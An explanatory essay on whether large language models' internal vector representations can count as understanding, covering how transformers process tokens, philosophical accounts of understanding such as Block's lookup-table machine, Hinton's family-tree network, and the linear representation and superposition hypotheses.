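# Can the vector representations of language models count as understanding?

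## The two kinds of representation and the question about them

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. What a model learns in training about grammar or the French Revolution is stored in numbers that no programmer wrote, and nobody can tell what most of them are for. People are usually thought to understand things differently, in that they have some idea of what exists and what causes what, and can explain at least part of it when asked.

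Researchers disagree about whether what happens inside a language model should be called "understanding". For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues polled specialists in language processing in May and June 2022. They asked whether a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of the 480 people who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields and found that 29% regarded current systems as intelligent. The two results do not show a trend, because the second survey was about current systems and about intelligence rather than understanding.

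One position in this dispute is that language models form real abstractions and store them as vectors, long lists of numbers whose arrangement comes from the statistics of how people use words. On this view, neither the model nor its users can read these abstractions by introspection, so a model may have abstract knowledge that nobody, including the model, can put into words. Judging this position requires some knowledge of what happens inside a model.

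### One sentence through a model

*Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, by Lee and Trott, follows the unfinished sentence "John wants his bank to cash the" through a simplified model. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. These seven words would probably make seven tokens, but a longer word may become several. For example, one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).

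The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. These numbers work like coordinates on a map. Latitude and longitude are enough to show that Washington is nearer to New York than to Paris. An embedding likewise gives each token a position, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "cat" is close to "dog" and "kitten". The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used 12,288 numbers for each token.

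At this stage "bank" has the same vector whether it means a lender or the side of a river. The layers then adjust the vectors to reflect context. Each layer alters every token's vector in two steps. An attention step compares the vectors of different tokens and moves information between those that match, for instance from "John" to "his". A feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. Information in these models moves only forwards through the text, so the vector at "bank" can draw on "John wants his" but not on "cash", and the vector at the last word, "the", must contain all the information needed for the prediction. From that last vector the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which should be high for "check" and close to zero for "grapes".

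Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, and they change with the input. For these seven words, GPT-3 produces about eight million activations across its 96 layers, counting only the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. The weights, which determine how each layer transforms its vectors, stay fixed once training ends.

Training sets the weights. The model assigns probabilities to the next token of some real text, and a separate program uses a method called back-propagation to work out how to adjust each weight so that the actual next token would have been more probable. This process repeats many times. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of models, the larger model has 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and its developers trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Developers usually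 train a model further to follow instructions. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge rather than adding a removable filter over them.

Usually, none of the 12,288 numbers stands for "financial institution" by itself. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) used the term "local representation" for a scheme with one unit for each thing. They noted that such a scheme is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) applied this idea to concepts. In current models, a feature, meaning a property or entity that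 the model distinguishes from others, often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

### Abstractions that introspection cannot reach

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) defines abstraction in a way that experiments can test. A representation is abstract if it encodes a relation, such as "antonym", and discards surface details, such as the question's language or format. The models in the study formed such representations, which remained consistent across languages and question types, but they seem to have relied on them less than one might expect. The vectors with the largest effect on the answers encoded something more like "antonym in multiple-choice format". A model can evidently have an abstract representation and solve a task mostly without using it, so finding one inside a network does not explain how the network solves the task.

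The usual explanation for why next-word prediction produces such patterns is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. As the linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of "puppy" and "dog". Both words appear near "bark", "leash", "fetch" and "vet", so a reader who had never seen either animal could guess that the words are related.

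A word's context includes the structure of the text as well as the neighbouring words. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in texts with nonsense strings and found that models could still make sense of the result, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The models had to rely on structural patterns in place of the missing words. This counts against the idea that a model is a table of which word tends to follow which, but not against the role of statistics. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas themselves call the ability pattern matching. Keller and Eisenmann argue more generally that a simple training objective does not imply simple machinery. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The analogy answers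 an objection, but it is not evidence of what any particular model contains.

The claim about introspection is harder to interpret because "opaque" has two senses. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in treating opacity as relative to an agent, so that a system is opaque *to* someone who lacks certain knowledge of it. A model's vectors may be opaque to outside observers, including users, developers and scientists. They may also be opaque to the system itself, which then cannot report them.

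Anyone who has a model's weights can print every one of them, but nobody can take in how so many numbers jointly produce an output. In the terms of *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), the weights are open to inspection but not surveyable. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) extends the point to training, where even designers with full access to the process may not understand how the network learns. In 2023 researchers had GPT-4 write explanations of what individual neurons in the older GPT-2 respond to. Keller and Eisenmann report that the explanations fitted more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority. Humphreys raises the possibility, discussed in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), that networks represent aspects of reality that humans cannot interpret at all.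 It is difficult to see how an experiment could establish this, because a pattern that nobody can interpret today might become interpretable with a better method.

The opacity of a model's representations to the model itself is a different problem. A model readily produces text about itself, but next-word training rewards likely text whether or not it matches the model's activations. To count as introspection, a report would have to depend on the model's internal states in a way unavailable to an outside observer. Several studies have trained models to describe their own activations and found that they do so better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether this is introspection, arguing that a model already works in its own representational space, while any other model first needs the activations translated.

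Neither kind of opacity implies the other. A brain scanner typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons in each small volume it measures, whereas researchers can read every activation of a network exactly. They might therefore learn to decode abstractions that the model cannot report. Psychologists have tended to face the reverse, since their subjects can report things that no scanner detects.

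### The human standard

Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe human understanding as based on concepts, which are internal models of things, situations, events and one's own states. Causal knowledge connects these concepts and lets a person predict unfamiliar cases, work out what would have happened otherwise, test guesses by intervening in the world, and explain the matter to somebody else. Their historical example is astronomy, where Kepler's ellipses replaced Ptolemy's circles upon circles, and Newton then explained the planets' motion by gravity, an account that was both more compact and causal. A network trained on 33 trillion tokens is very far from this kind of understanding, which needs little data and relies on small models.

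Newton's mechanics, however, makes human understanding look better than it usually is. It was the achievement of a science, and most people have a much patchier grasp of why the planets move. Mitchell and Krakauer concede that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition and that researchers still dispute what concepts are.

Their caution about models draws on a test of BERT, an early language model. Each question gave an argument, for example that felons should be allowed to vote because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT then had to choose the statement that fitted the argument, either that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. It scored almost as well as people. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice, and when they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT's score fell to roughly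 the level of guessing. BERT is now obsolete and the result can't be used to judge present models, but it shows why a correct answer is weak evidence about what produced it.

But Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations spurious if a system could use them, on a scale no person could handle, to do everything that understanding lets people do. They describe AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system, and AlphaFold, its predictor of protein structures, as bringing an "alien" intuition to their fields, and suggest that AI may have created new modes of understanding, with strengths and limits unlike those of human understanding.

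Mitchell returned to the subject in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. She grants that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. She also points to failures that would be odd in a person. For example, models that Apple's researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on simple word problems after the researchers added an irrelevant remark, in one case about the size of some kiwis. She concludes that whatever world models such systems may have "are not like ours". Errors of this kind do support a difference, but the 2023 suggestion of distinct modes of understanding leaves open the possibility that the models understand in a different way.

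### Questions that the debate runs together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several questions as one, such as whether a model represents abstractions and whether it represents causal structure. Antonymy is an abstract relation but not a causal one, so a model could represent it perfectly and have no grasp of causes. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) suggests that a model may handle gravity through specific anecdotes about falling things without representing it as a universal law, and that this is often enough to imitate human causal reasoning.

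Still, language models may learn more about causes from text than that contrast implies. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language* (2026) examines the difference between properties that things have because of the kind of thing they are (dogs have four legs) and properties that are merely common among them (barns are red). People distinguish the two even when differences in how common the properties are have been accounted for, apparently because they rely on causal models. GPT-4 largely made the same distinction, though earlier language models did not. Nobody yet knows how it does this, and it could match people's judgements by a different method.

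A further question is whether a model's states are about anything. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a term that is not specific to intending. Sceptics object that even a model that uses the word "tickle" correctly has never felt a tickle. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) identifies five positions, which differ partly on whether a model has inferential semantics (roughly, its words stand in the right relations to other words) or referential semantics, which connects words to things. Rich abstractions could give a model inferential semantics without settling whether its words refer to anything.

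A model's ability to explain a concept can also differ from its ability to use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to apply it, in ways that no human who could give the definition would. If abstractions lie beyond introspection, one would also expect the reverse, where a model applies a concept reliably but explains poorly how it does so.

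Which of these properties a model needs in order to understand depends partly on how "understanding" is defined. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, separate accounts that look for the right internal representation from accounts that look for the right range of abilities, and a model might count as understanding on one kind of account but not the other. Lin attributes functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, to current models, but not embodied, experiential understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) instead asks which mechanism carries out a given task, because the same model can contain both mechanisms that involve no understanding and internal organisation that merits the term. Whether a model understands may therefore vary from task to task.

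## What understanding could consist in

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, such as a chatbot and English grammar. They call an account of understanding model-based if it requires the right internal representation, and ability-based if it requires the right abilities. They don't favor either kind. Either kind can also include a requirement about how the system acquired its representation or abilities, or about what it consciously experiences.

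What a test score shows about understanding depends on which account of understanding we adopt. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored within the top 10% on the bar exam. In a law graduate, such a score is good evidence of understanding, because graduates who do well can usually also handle cases unlike those in the exam. It was less clear that GPT-4 could do this. Its score alone would have established that it understood the law only on an account where legal understanding consists in doing well on the exam.

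### Two programs that predict a fall

The framework's main example has two imaginary programs, each of which receives a number of seconds and returns the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a table of observations, with one entry for 1 second, another for 2 seconds and so on. It gets 83% of the questions on a particular test right. EQUATION works the distance out from Newtonian physics, using the formula

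d = ½ × g × t²

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For 1 second it returns 4.9 metres and for 2 seconds 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out the air, which slows real objects down, so EQUATION can be less accurate than a table of real measurements. It gets only 76% of the same test right.

Two scientists could agree on all of this and still disagree about which program understands falling objects better. On a model-based account, EQUATION does, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. If the time doubles, the distance quadruples. LOOK-UP's entries follow roughly the same pattern, but nothing in the program represents it. EQUATION therefore counts as understanding better even when the two programs give identical answers. Model-based accounts also allow for degrees of understanding.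 A model containing Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one containing only Kepler's laws of the planets, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's.

Model-based accounts have trouble with representations that a system has but does not use. Someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation does not seem to understand it, even if a scan showed that their brain encodes it. Language models may also encode information they do not use, as the antonym experiments described earlier suggest. A defender of a model-based account therefore has to say which internal properties matter and show that the system uses them.

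On an ability-based account, the verdict depends on which abilities count. If only the test score matters, LOOK-UP comes out ahead. But if somebody asks both programs about a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP fails because it has no entry for that time. AI researchers often treat failure on new cases as a failure of understanding, and by that standard EQUATION does better here too. How much it understands is less clear. If it does well on objects falling in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests would narrow this down, but any claim about a general ability goes beyond the answers anyone has checked. Even people who favour ability-based accounts therefore have a reason to look inside a system.

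The comparison is more complicated if understanding also depends on a program's history. If people filled LOOK-UP's table with real measurements, the program is directly connected to real falls, including the effects of the air, and might have a narrow kind of understanding. Chen and colleagues think it would be too generous to say that it also understands gravity or Newton's laws. They don't specify EQUATION's history, though it is hard to see how anyone could have arrived at the formula without measurements.

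Not everyone agrees that history matters this much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts Jonathan Kvanvig's example of a dyslexic reader of an inaccurate history of the Comanche who, by a fluke, misreads every error as the truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand the subject, but Duncan Pritchard and others deny that anyone can gain understanding by that kind of luck. A language model's abilities are not a fluke, since training produced them from text that people wrote, though whether such text connects the model to the right things is a separate dispute.

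### A machine with a reply to everything

LOOK-UP's table is short, so it is easy to find remarks it doesn't cover. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a table with no gaps to refute the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions all make sense. To make the replies convincing, they might choose those that a particular person would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

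When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. It goes on like this for the whole hour. Its replies are always sensible, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, it is because a programmer thought of it and put it in the list.

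Block was writing about intelligence, but the example applies to understanding as well, and it is a harder case for ability-based accounts than LOOK-UP. New questions cannot expose the machine, because within the hour there are no new questions. Anyone who denies that it understands apparently has to appeal to how it works inside. (John Searle's better-known Chinese room, in which a man answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, also separates good answers from understanding.)

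The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for the hour. This gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is by definition. This seems right as a reply to a definition, but it makes the example less relevant to real systems. DeepSeek-V4's training text was only about 3 × 10^13 tokens. A model that had memorised all of it would still have stored almost none of the conversations it might encounter, so a language model that copes with unfamiliar conversations cannot be using Block's table.

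Block also considers a revised definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. He points out that this definition already sets a condition on what happens inside the machine, so it concedes his main point. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply that calls Block's argument unsound, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than the nature of its internal processes.

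A program might fake intelligence without so large a table. Block suggests combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. If the user mentioned a father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. A sceptic could regard a language model as a version of this hybrid with far more memory and much better tricks. BERT's reliance on words such as "not" was a trick of this kind. Block's argument does not settle whether the sceptic is right about current models. He thinks his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, but admits he cannot say exactly what that richness is.

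Block's argument also allows a system to be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals, and whose minds we then find work by very different mechanisms. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they are not intelligent. Retrieving somebody else's replies from a list disqualifies a machine, but many other kinds of processing, including very alien ones, might not.

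### Seeing how things hang together

Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding means seeing how things are connected. A person can know that it is raining while knowing very little else about rain, but understanding seems to need more connections, even in simple cases. To understand why a cup of coffee spilled, one has to connect the spill with something else, such as a knee that knocked the table.

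Philosophers disagree about how much more it needs. Bradford Skow describes a person who knows that a strip of litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid, but who has no idea how acid has that effect. Skow thinks this person does not yet understand why the paper turned red. Stephen Grimm, who later worked on the framework with Chen, objects that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People seem to understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, but few could describe the mechanism.

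"Seeing" is only a metaphor. James Woodward replaces it with an ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" EQUATION does better than LOOK-UP by this standard, since it can calculate what would happen if the fall lasted longer. But it can't calculate what would happen on the Moon, where gravity is weaker, because that requires a different value of g and the program as described accepts only a time. Nor can it calculate the effect of thicker air, because the formula doesn't account for air at all. A physics student who knows the same formula could change g and would probably know that the air matters, so the student understands more than the program.

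Grimm describes such a student as having a "mobile" map of how things depend on one another. The map might have arrows from Z to S, and from S to both R and X. Someone who has properly grasped it can work out that changing S will affect R and X but not Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and anticipate how altering one part will affect the others.

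Alison Hills gives a more detailed account of understanding why something is so. Someone with this understanding can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also infer the conclusion from the reason, supply the reason when given the conclusion, and do both for similar but not identical cases. In Hills's example, someone tells me that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. I might believe them but have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. I would then have a true belief about the reason but very little ability to use it.

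Other philosophers doubt that understanding involves any special ability. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires an ability, because one must be able to get the colour right if it changes. Kareem Khalifa holds that to understand something is to know a correct explanation of it, and Grimm (2006) also classes understanding as a kind of knowledge in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*. These views are awkward to apply to machines, because philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief and disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing belief with other representations that have similar causal or explanatory content.

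The connections that a person understands might hold between their beliefs, so that one statement follows from others. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues instead that we primarily understand causal relationships in the world, or more broadly the relationships that determine what is possible there. This standard is harder for a language model to meet, because the model could represent how sentences about gravity follow from one another without grasping gravity. But it does not rule out vectors as a means of understanding. People can use a good street map to understand how Manhattan's streets are laid out, even though the object of their understanding is Manhattan rather than the map.

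The most relevant dispute for abstractions inaccessible to introspection is whether understanding has to be something one can put into words. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to give reasons. Someone who sorts chicks by sex may know which are female without being able to say how they can tell, but it would be odd to say that someone understood the American Civil War if they could explain nothing about it. Grimm thinks that understanding, like knowledge, can be inarticulate.

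On Zagzebski's view, a system that understands a subject, in this case the war, must be able to explain it, but need not be able to report its own representations. Historians can explain a war without knowing anything about their neurons, and a language model might likewise explain something well without having access to the vectors it used.

### Understanding with false assumptions

EQUATION's formula is strictly false of any object that falls through air. Science uses many such idealisations, including frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents. Most philosophers think knowledge must be true to the facts. If understanding must be too, it is puzzling that these falsehoods help us understand anything.

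Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding does not always require truth. She compares an idealisation to a paint sample, which can show a customer what a shade is like even if it differs slightly from the actual shade. Angela Potochnik agrees, but on the grounds that the systems scientists study contain so many causal patterns that they have to pick out a few and misrepresent the rest.

Michael Strevens thinks that idealisations work by showing which factors make no difference. The ideal gas law can treat gas molecules as if no long-range forces acted between them because those forces are too small to affect the behaviour it explains. Those who hold that understanding requires truth can use this idea to argue that all the understanding an idealised theory provides comes from its accurate part.

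The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because everyone agrees that some falsehoods are incompatible with understanding. If faulty wiring burned a house down, a person who blames lightning does not understand why it burned down. Understanding a whole subject may be compatible with more error than understanding why one event happened, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* discusses the two cases separately. A language model that gets some facts about gravity wrong, or represents it in a simplified way, could therefore still understand it to some degree. It would matter whether the errors affect its answers to important questions. For example, ignoring air resistance greatly changes the predicted fall of a feather, but hardly changes that of a stone dropped from a table.

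### The case for requiring consciousness

None of the standards so far includes experience. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes between being able to explain something, being able to use it, and having the subjective experience of understanding it (reported in Defays, 2026, *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*). A system might have the first two without the third, which raises the question of whether we should say that it understands.

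In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) argues that experience is central to grasping, and that grasping is what understanding adds to belief. One of his examples is Jane, who has smoked for more than fifteen years, is fully informed of the dangers, and quits only when a colleague develops lung cancer. In his view, she learns nothing that should change her mind, but finally grasps what she already believed. Similarly, schoolchildren can learn that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, and grasp it better once they picture a basketball beside an apple seed.

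The main alternative is that grasping a thought means being able to draw the right inferences from it. Bourget replies that every statement has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many, so if grasp were the proportion of consequences one can draw, everyone's grasp of everything would be zero. He also thinks that inference is not enough. From the Sun's volume, about 1.412 × 10^18 cubic kilometres, he can infer that the Sun is larger than his house and would make a bad tennis ball, but he does not feel that he really grasps how big it is. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, endorses these arguments and proposes that we grasp something when what we experience matches what we think.

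The objection about proportions is not very damaging, because Woodward and Hills pick out certain kinds of question that a person who understands should be able to answer, rather than counting consequences. They do still need to justify their choice of questions. The example of the Sun is more persuasive, but if nobody grasps the Sun's volume, then astronomers understand the Sun without grasping how big it is, and grasping in this sense cannot be necessary for scientific understanding. Bourget suggests that with large numbers people mostly grasp symbols and rules, which let them imitate a thinker who grasps the numbers themselves. Sceptics say something very similar about language models, and if that means the models don't understand, then people don't understand much of the arithmetic they do either.

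Another argument against the requirement is that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Conspiracy theorists often have the feeling, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people tend to think they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they do not. This does not refute Bourget's view, because his examples are mostly about experiencing the thing understood, for instance by picturing it. Chen and colleagues make a suggestion that does apply to his view. Perhaps nobody can form an adequate internal model of love without having experienced love, but once the model exists, the understanding consists in the model. Experience would then be how people come to understand love, and it would be an open question whether a machine could come to understand it in some other way.

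The requirement of relevant experience is quite plausible for some targets. It is hard to believe that anybody fully understands grief or the look of red without it. The requirement is much less plausible for grammar or falling objects. There is also no accepted way to measure experience, so anyone who applied the requirement to every target could not find out whether a language model understands anything.

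### Which system, and what it is supposed to understand

The question "Does ChatGPT understand logic problems?" could be about language models in general, one trained model on its own, or that model with access to tools, the internet or a person who guides it through the steps. It could also be about the model and the person together, in which case the pair could understand a problem that neither understands alone. Questions about people are ambiguous in the same way. We can ask whether a graduate understands logic with or without pencil and paper, and whether the scientific community understands something that no single scientist does.

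The answers can easily differ. Suppose that a language model writes and runs a short program to calculate how far a stone falls in 2.5 seconds. The program is in effect a copy of EQUATION, and the model and program together will get the answer right. This is evidence that the model can find and apply the formula, but not that its vectors represent how distance depends on time. The claim that vectors contain real abstractions is about the trained model itself, so results with tools support that claim only where the tools did not supply the abstraction. This is hard to check in many commercial chatbots, because they pass different questions to different models behind the scenes.

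It is equally important to specify what is being understood. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models can infer what a speaker leaves unsaid. If a speaker's only praise for a colleague is that they are always on time, a model can work out that the speaker may not think highly of them. This is fairly sophisticated linguistic understanding, at least on an ability-based account, but it has no bearing on whether the model understands falling stones.

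The right standard also depends on what is being understood. Philosophical accounts of how things are connected are mostly about the natural world and other people, and deal much less with languages. It makes sense to ask what would happen if gravity had been different, but it is odd to ask this about the word "gravity". Many philosophers have followed Ludwig Wittgenstein in thinking that understanding a word means using it appropriately in different contexts. A model could use "gravity" well in conversation and still be unable to work out what would happen to a dropped stone if gravity were half as strong.

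## How a model trained on text stores abstractions as directions

In model-based accounts, understanding depends on what a system represents, which is hard to find out for a network with billions of connections. In the mid-1980s Hinton trained a network small enough to inspect completely. It learned facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and the same family tree structure. Each fact had three parts, such as Colin, *has aunt*, Jennifer, and the network had to predict the third from the first two, much as a language model predicts the next word.

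Each person had their own input unit, so the input made no two people more alike than any other two. The signal then passed through a layer of only six units. Hinton found that, by the end of training, one of these units mostly separated the English from the Italians and another tracked which branch of the family a person belonged to. A third tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, although no fact in the training set mentioned generations. None of the six encoded a person's sex. The first person's sex would not have helped, because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always female).

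Most of the units ignored nationality, so Colin ended up with nearly the same pattern as Alfonso, who has the same place in the Italian tree. Colin and Alfonso never appear in the same fact, but they have the same relationships to similar people, so the network can reduce its errors by giving them similar patterns. A change to the weights that corrects an answer about Colin then tends to improve the answer about Alfonso too. Words that people use alike come to have similar vectors in much the same way.

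Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams reported in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) that it got all four right. In a second run from different random starting weights, described in Hinton's fuller account, it got three. Four questions make a very small test, but the network could not have passed it by remembering which names went together, because each person in the test had appeared in training with other answers and never with the correct one. Hinton's explanation was that the network had learned small rules about features. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship is *has husband*, the answer should be old too, whoever the people are.

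He wrote that one can list the people for whom a unit is active and so avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands what *old* means". By the *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol in June 2025, he was calling today's language models descendants of this network and claiming that they understand language much as people do. He also said that the network had united two theories of meaning, that a word's meaning is a set of features and that it lies in the word's relations to other words. The network supports that point, since it learned the features from the relations.

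### One state for many descriptions

In Hinton's data each person had one name, but ordinary text refers to the same thing in many ways. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* uses the Golden Gate Bridge to explain how this affects a model. The bridge may appear as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", as an orange bridge, or under descriptions in other languages. If a model learned separately which words tend to follow each description, it would have to learn that the bridge opened in 1937 once for every description, and it couldn't apply that fact to a new one. If all the descriptions lead to the same internal state, the model needs to connect that state with 1937 only once. Training strengthens this shared state because it improves the model's predictions, even for rare descriptions.

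The same pressure to predict the next word also limits what a model learns. It learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge because different words follow them. Training would not push the model to draw a distinction that never affected the next word, just as Hinton's network did not need the sex of the first person to predict its answer. A model's abstractions are therefore suited to predicting text, and some may not match any human concept. All this explains why shared states would be useful, but showing that a particular model has them requires evidence from inside the model.

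### Reading a feature off a vector

The most influential idea about the form of such states is the linear representation hypothesis. On this hypothesis each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and an activation vector is roughly the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The best-known evidence, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite among other results, is that in some sets of word vectors king − man + woman comes out close to queen. One would expect this if "king" and "queen" shared a royalty direction and differed along a gender direction. (The match is rougher than its fame suggests, because the usual procedure does not allow "king" itself as an answer.)

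To read a feature off an activation vector x, one computes

w · x + b

where w is a list of weights that points in the feature's direction and b is a fixed offset. The dot product w · x multiplies each number in x by the matching number in w and adds up the results. If x is (3, 1, 2), w is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and b is −1, the reading is 1.8 + 0 + 1.6 − 1 = 2.4. A vector that pointed away from w would give a negative reading, which many networks turn into zero.

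Units in a network start with this same calculation, so the next layer can use a feature stored as a direction in one step. Elhage and colleagues take this as a reason to expect features to be stored as directions, since a model would need more layers to use information stored in a more complicated form. A linear probe does the same calculation from outside the network. The meaning of the resulting number depends on the feature. For loudness, it may reflect how loud the thing described is, while for a particular bridge it reflects how strongly the text points to that bridge.

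Directions also help explain how the attention step adjusts the vector for an ambiguous word such as "bank" to its context. The step computes a vector called a query from "bank" and a vector called a key from each word up to that point. It takes the dot product of the query with every key and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the earlier words "water" and "mud" get weights of 0.6 and 0.3. The step also computes a vector called a value from each word, and it adds 0.6 times the value from "water" and 0.3 times the value from "mud" to the vector for "bank". If both values point partly in a river direction, the vector for "bank" now does too. The feed-forward step can then add what the model has stored about riverbanks.

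### More features than dimensions

Each layer of GPT-3 uses vectors with 12,288 dimensions. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, so that no feature interfered with reading another, a layer could hold at most 12,288 features. That seems far too few for everything people write about. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap.

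Three features in a plane show how it can work. Features A, B and C are arrows of length 1 from the same point, each at 120 degrees to the other two. A feature's reading is the dot product of its arrow with the activation vector. For two arrows of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so any two of these arrows have a dot product of −0.5. When only A is active, the activation vector is A's arrow, so A reads 1 while B and C each read −0.5. The readings for B and C are errors, since neither feature is present, but a threshold that turns negative numbers into zero removes them. When A and B are both active, the activation vector is the sum of their arrows. A then gets 1 from its own arrow and −0.5 from B's, so it reads only 0.5, as does B.

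| Active features | Readings of A, B and C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no method of reading could then distinguish this case from the one where nothing is active.

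Storing more features than there are dimensions works well only if the features are rarely active together, which is plausible for text. A passage about the Eiffel Tower is seldom also about quantum physics. Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

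Large models have much more room. Two directions chosen at random are within two degrees of a right angle about 2% of the time in a plane, but about 99.99% of the time in 12,288 dimensions. That many dimensions can hold more than ten trillion directions with every pair within six degrees of a right angle. *Mechanistic Indicators* repeats an estimate that 100 dimensions could easily fit 100,000 directions at 88 to 92 degrees to one another. This is too high, since a bound from Shi and colleagues shows that at least one pair would have to be more than five degrees from a right angle.

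A model with room for many directions may not be able to use them all at once. If ten other features are active and each overlaps with feature A by 0.1, the overlaps could add up to a reading of 1 for A when it is absent. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) therefore describes a network with far more features than neurons but far fewer *active* features than neurons. The number that can be active at once also depends on how the network reads them. According to Shi and colleagues, if a single linear step must work for every combination, the number of dimensions needed grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, whereas with more elaborate methods it grows roughly in proportion. Computing with features can also take more room than storing them.

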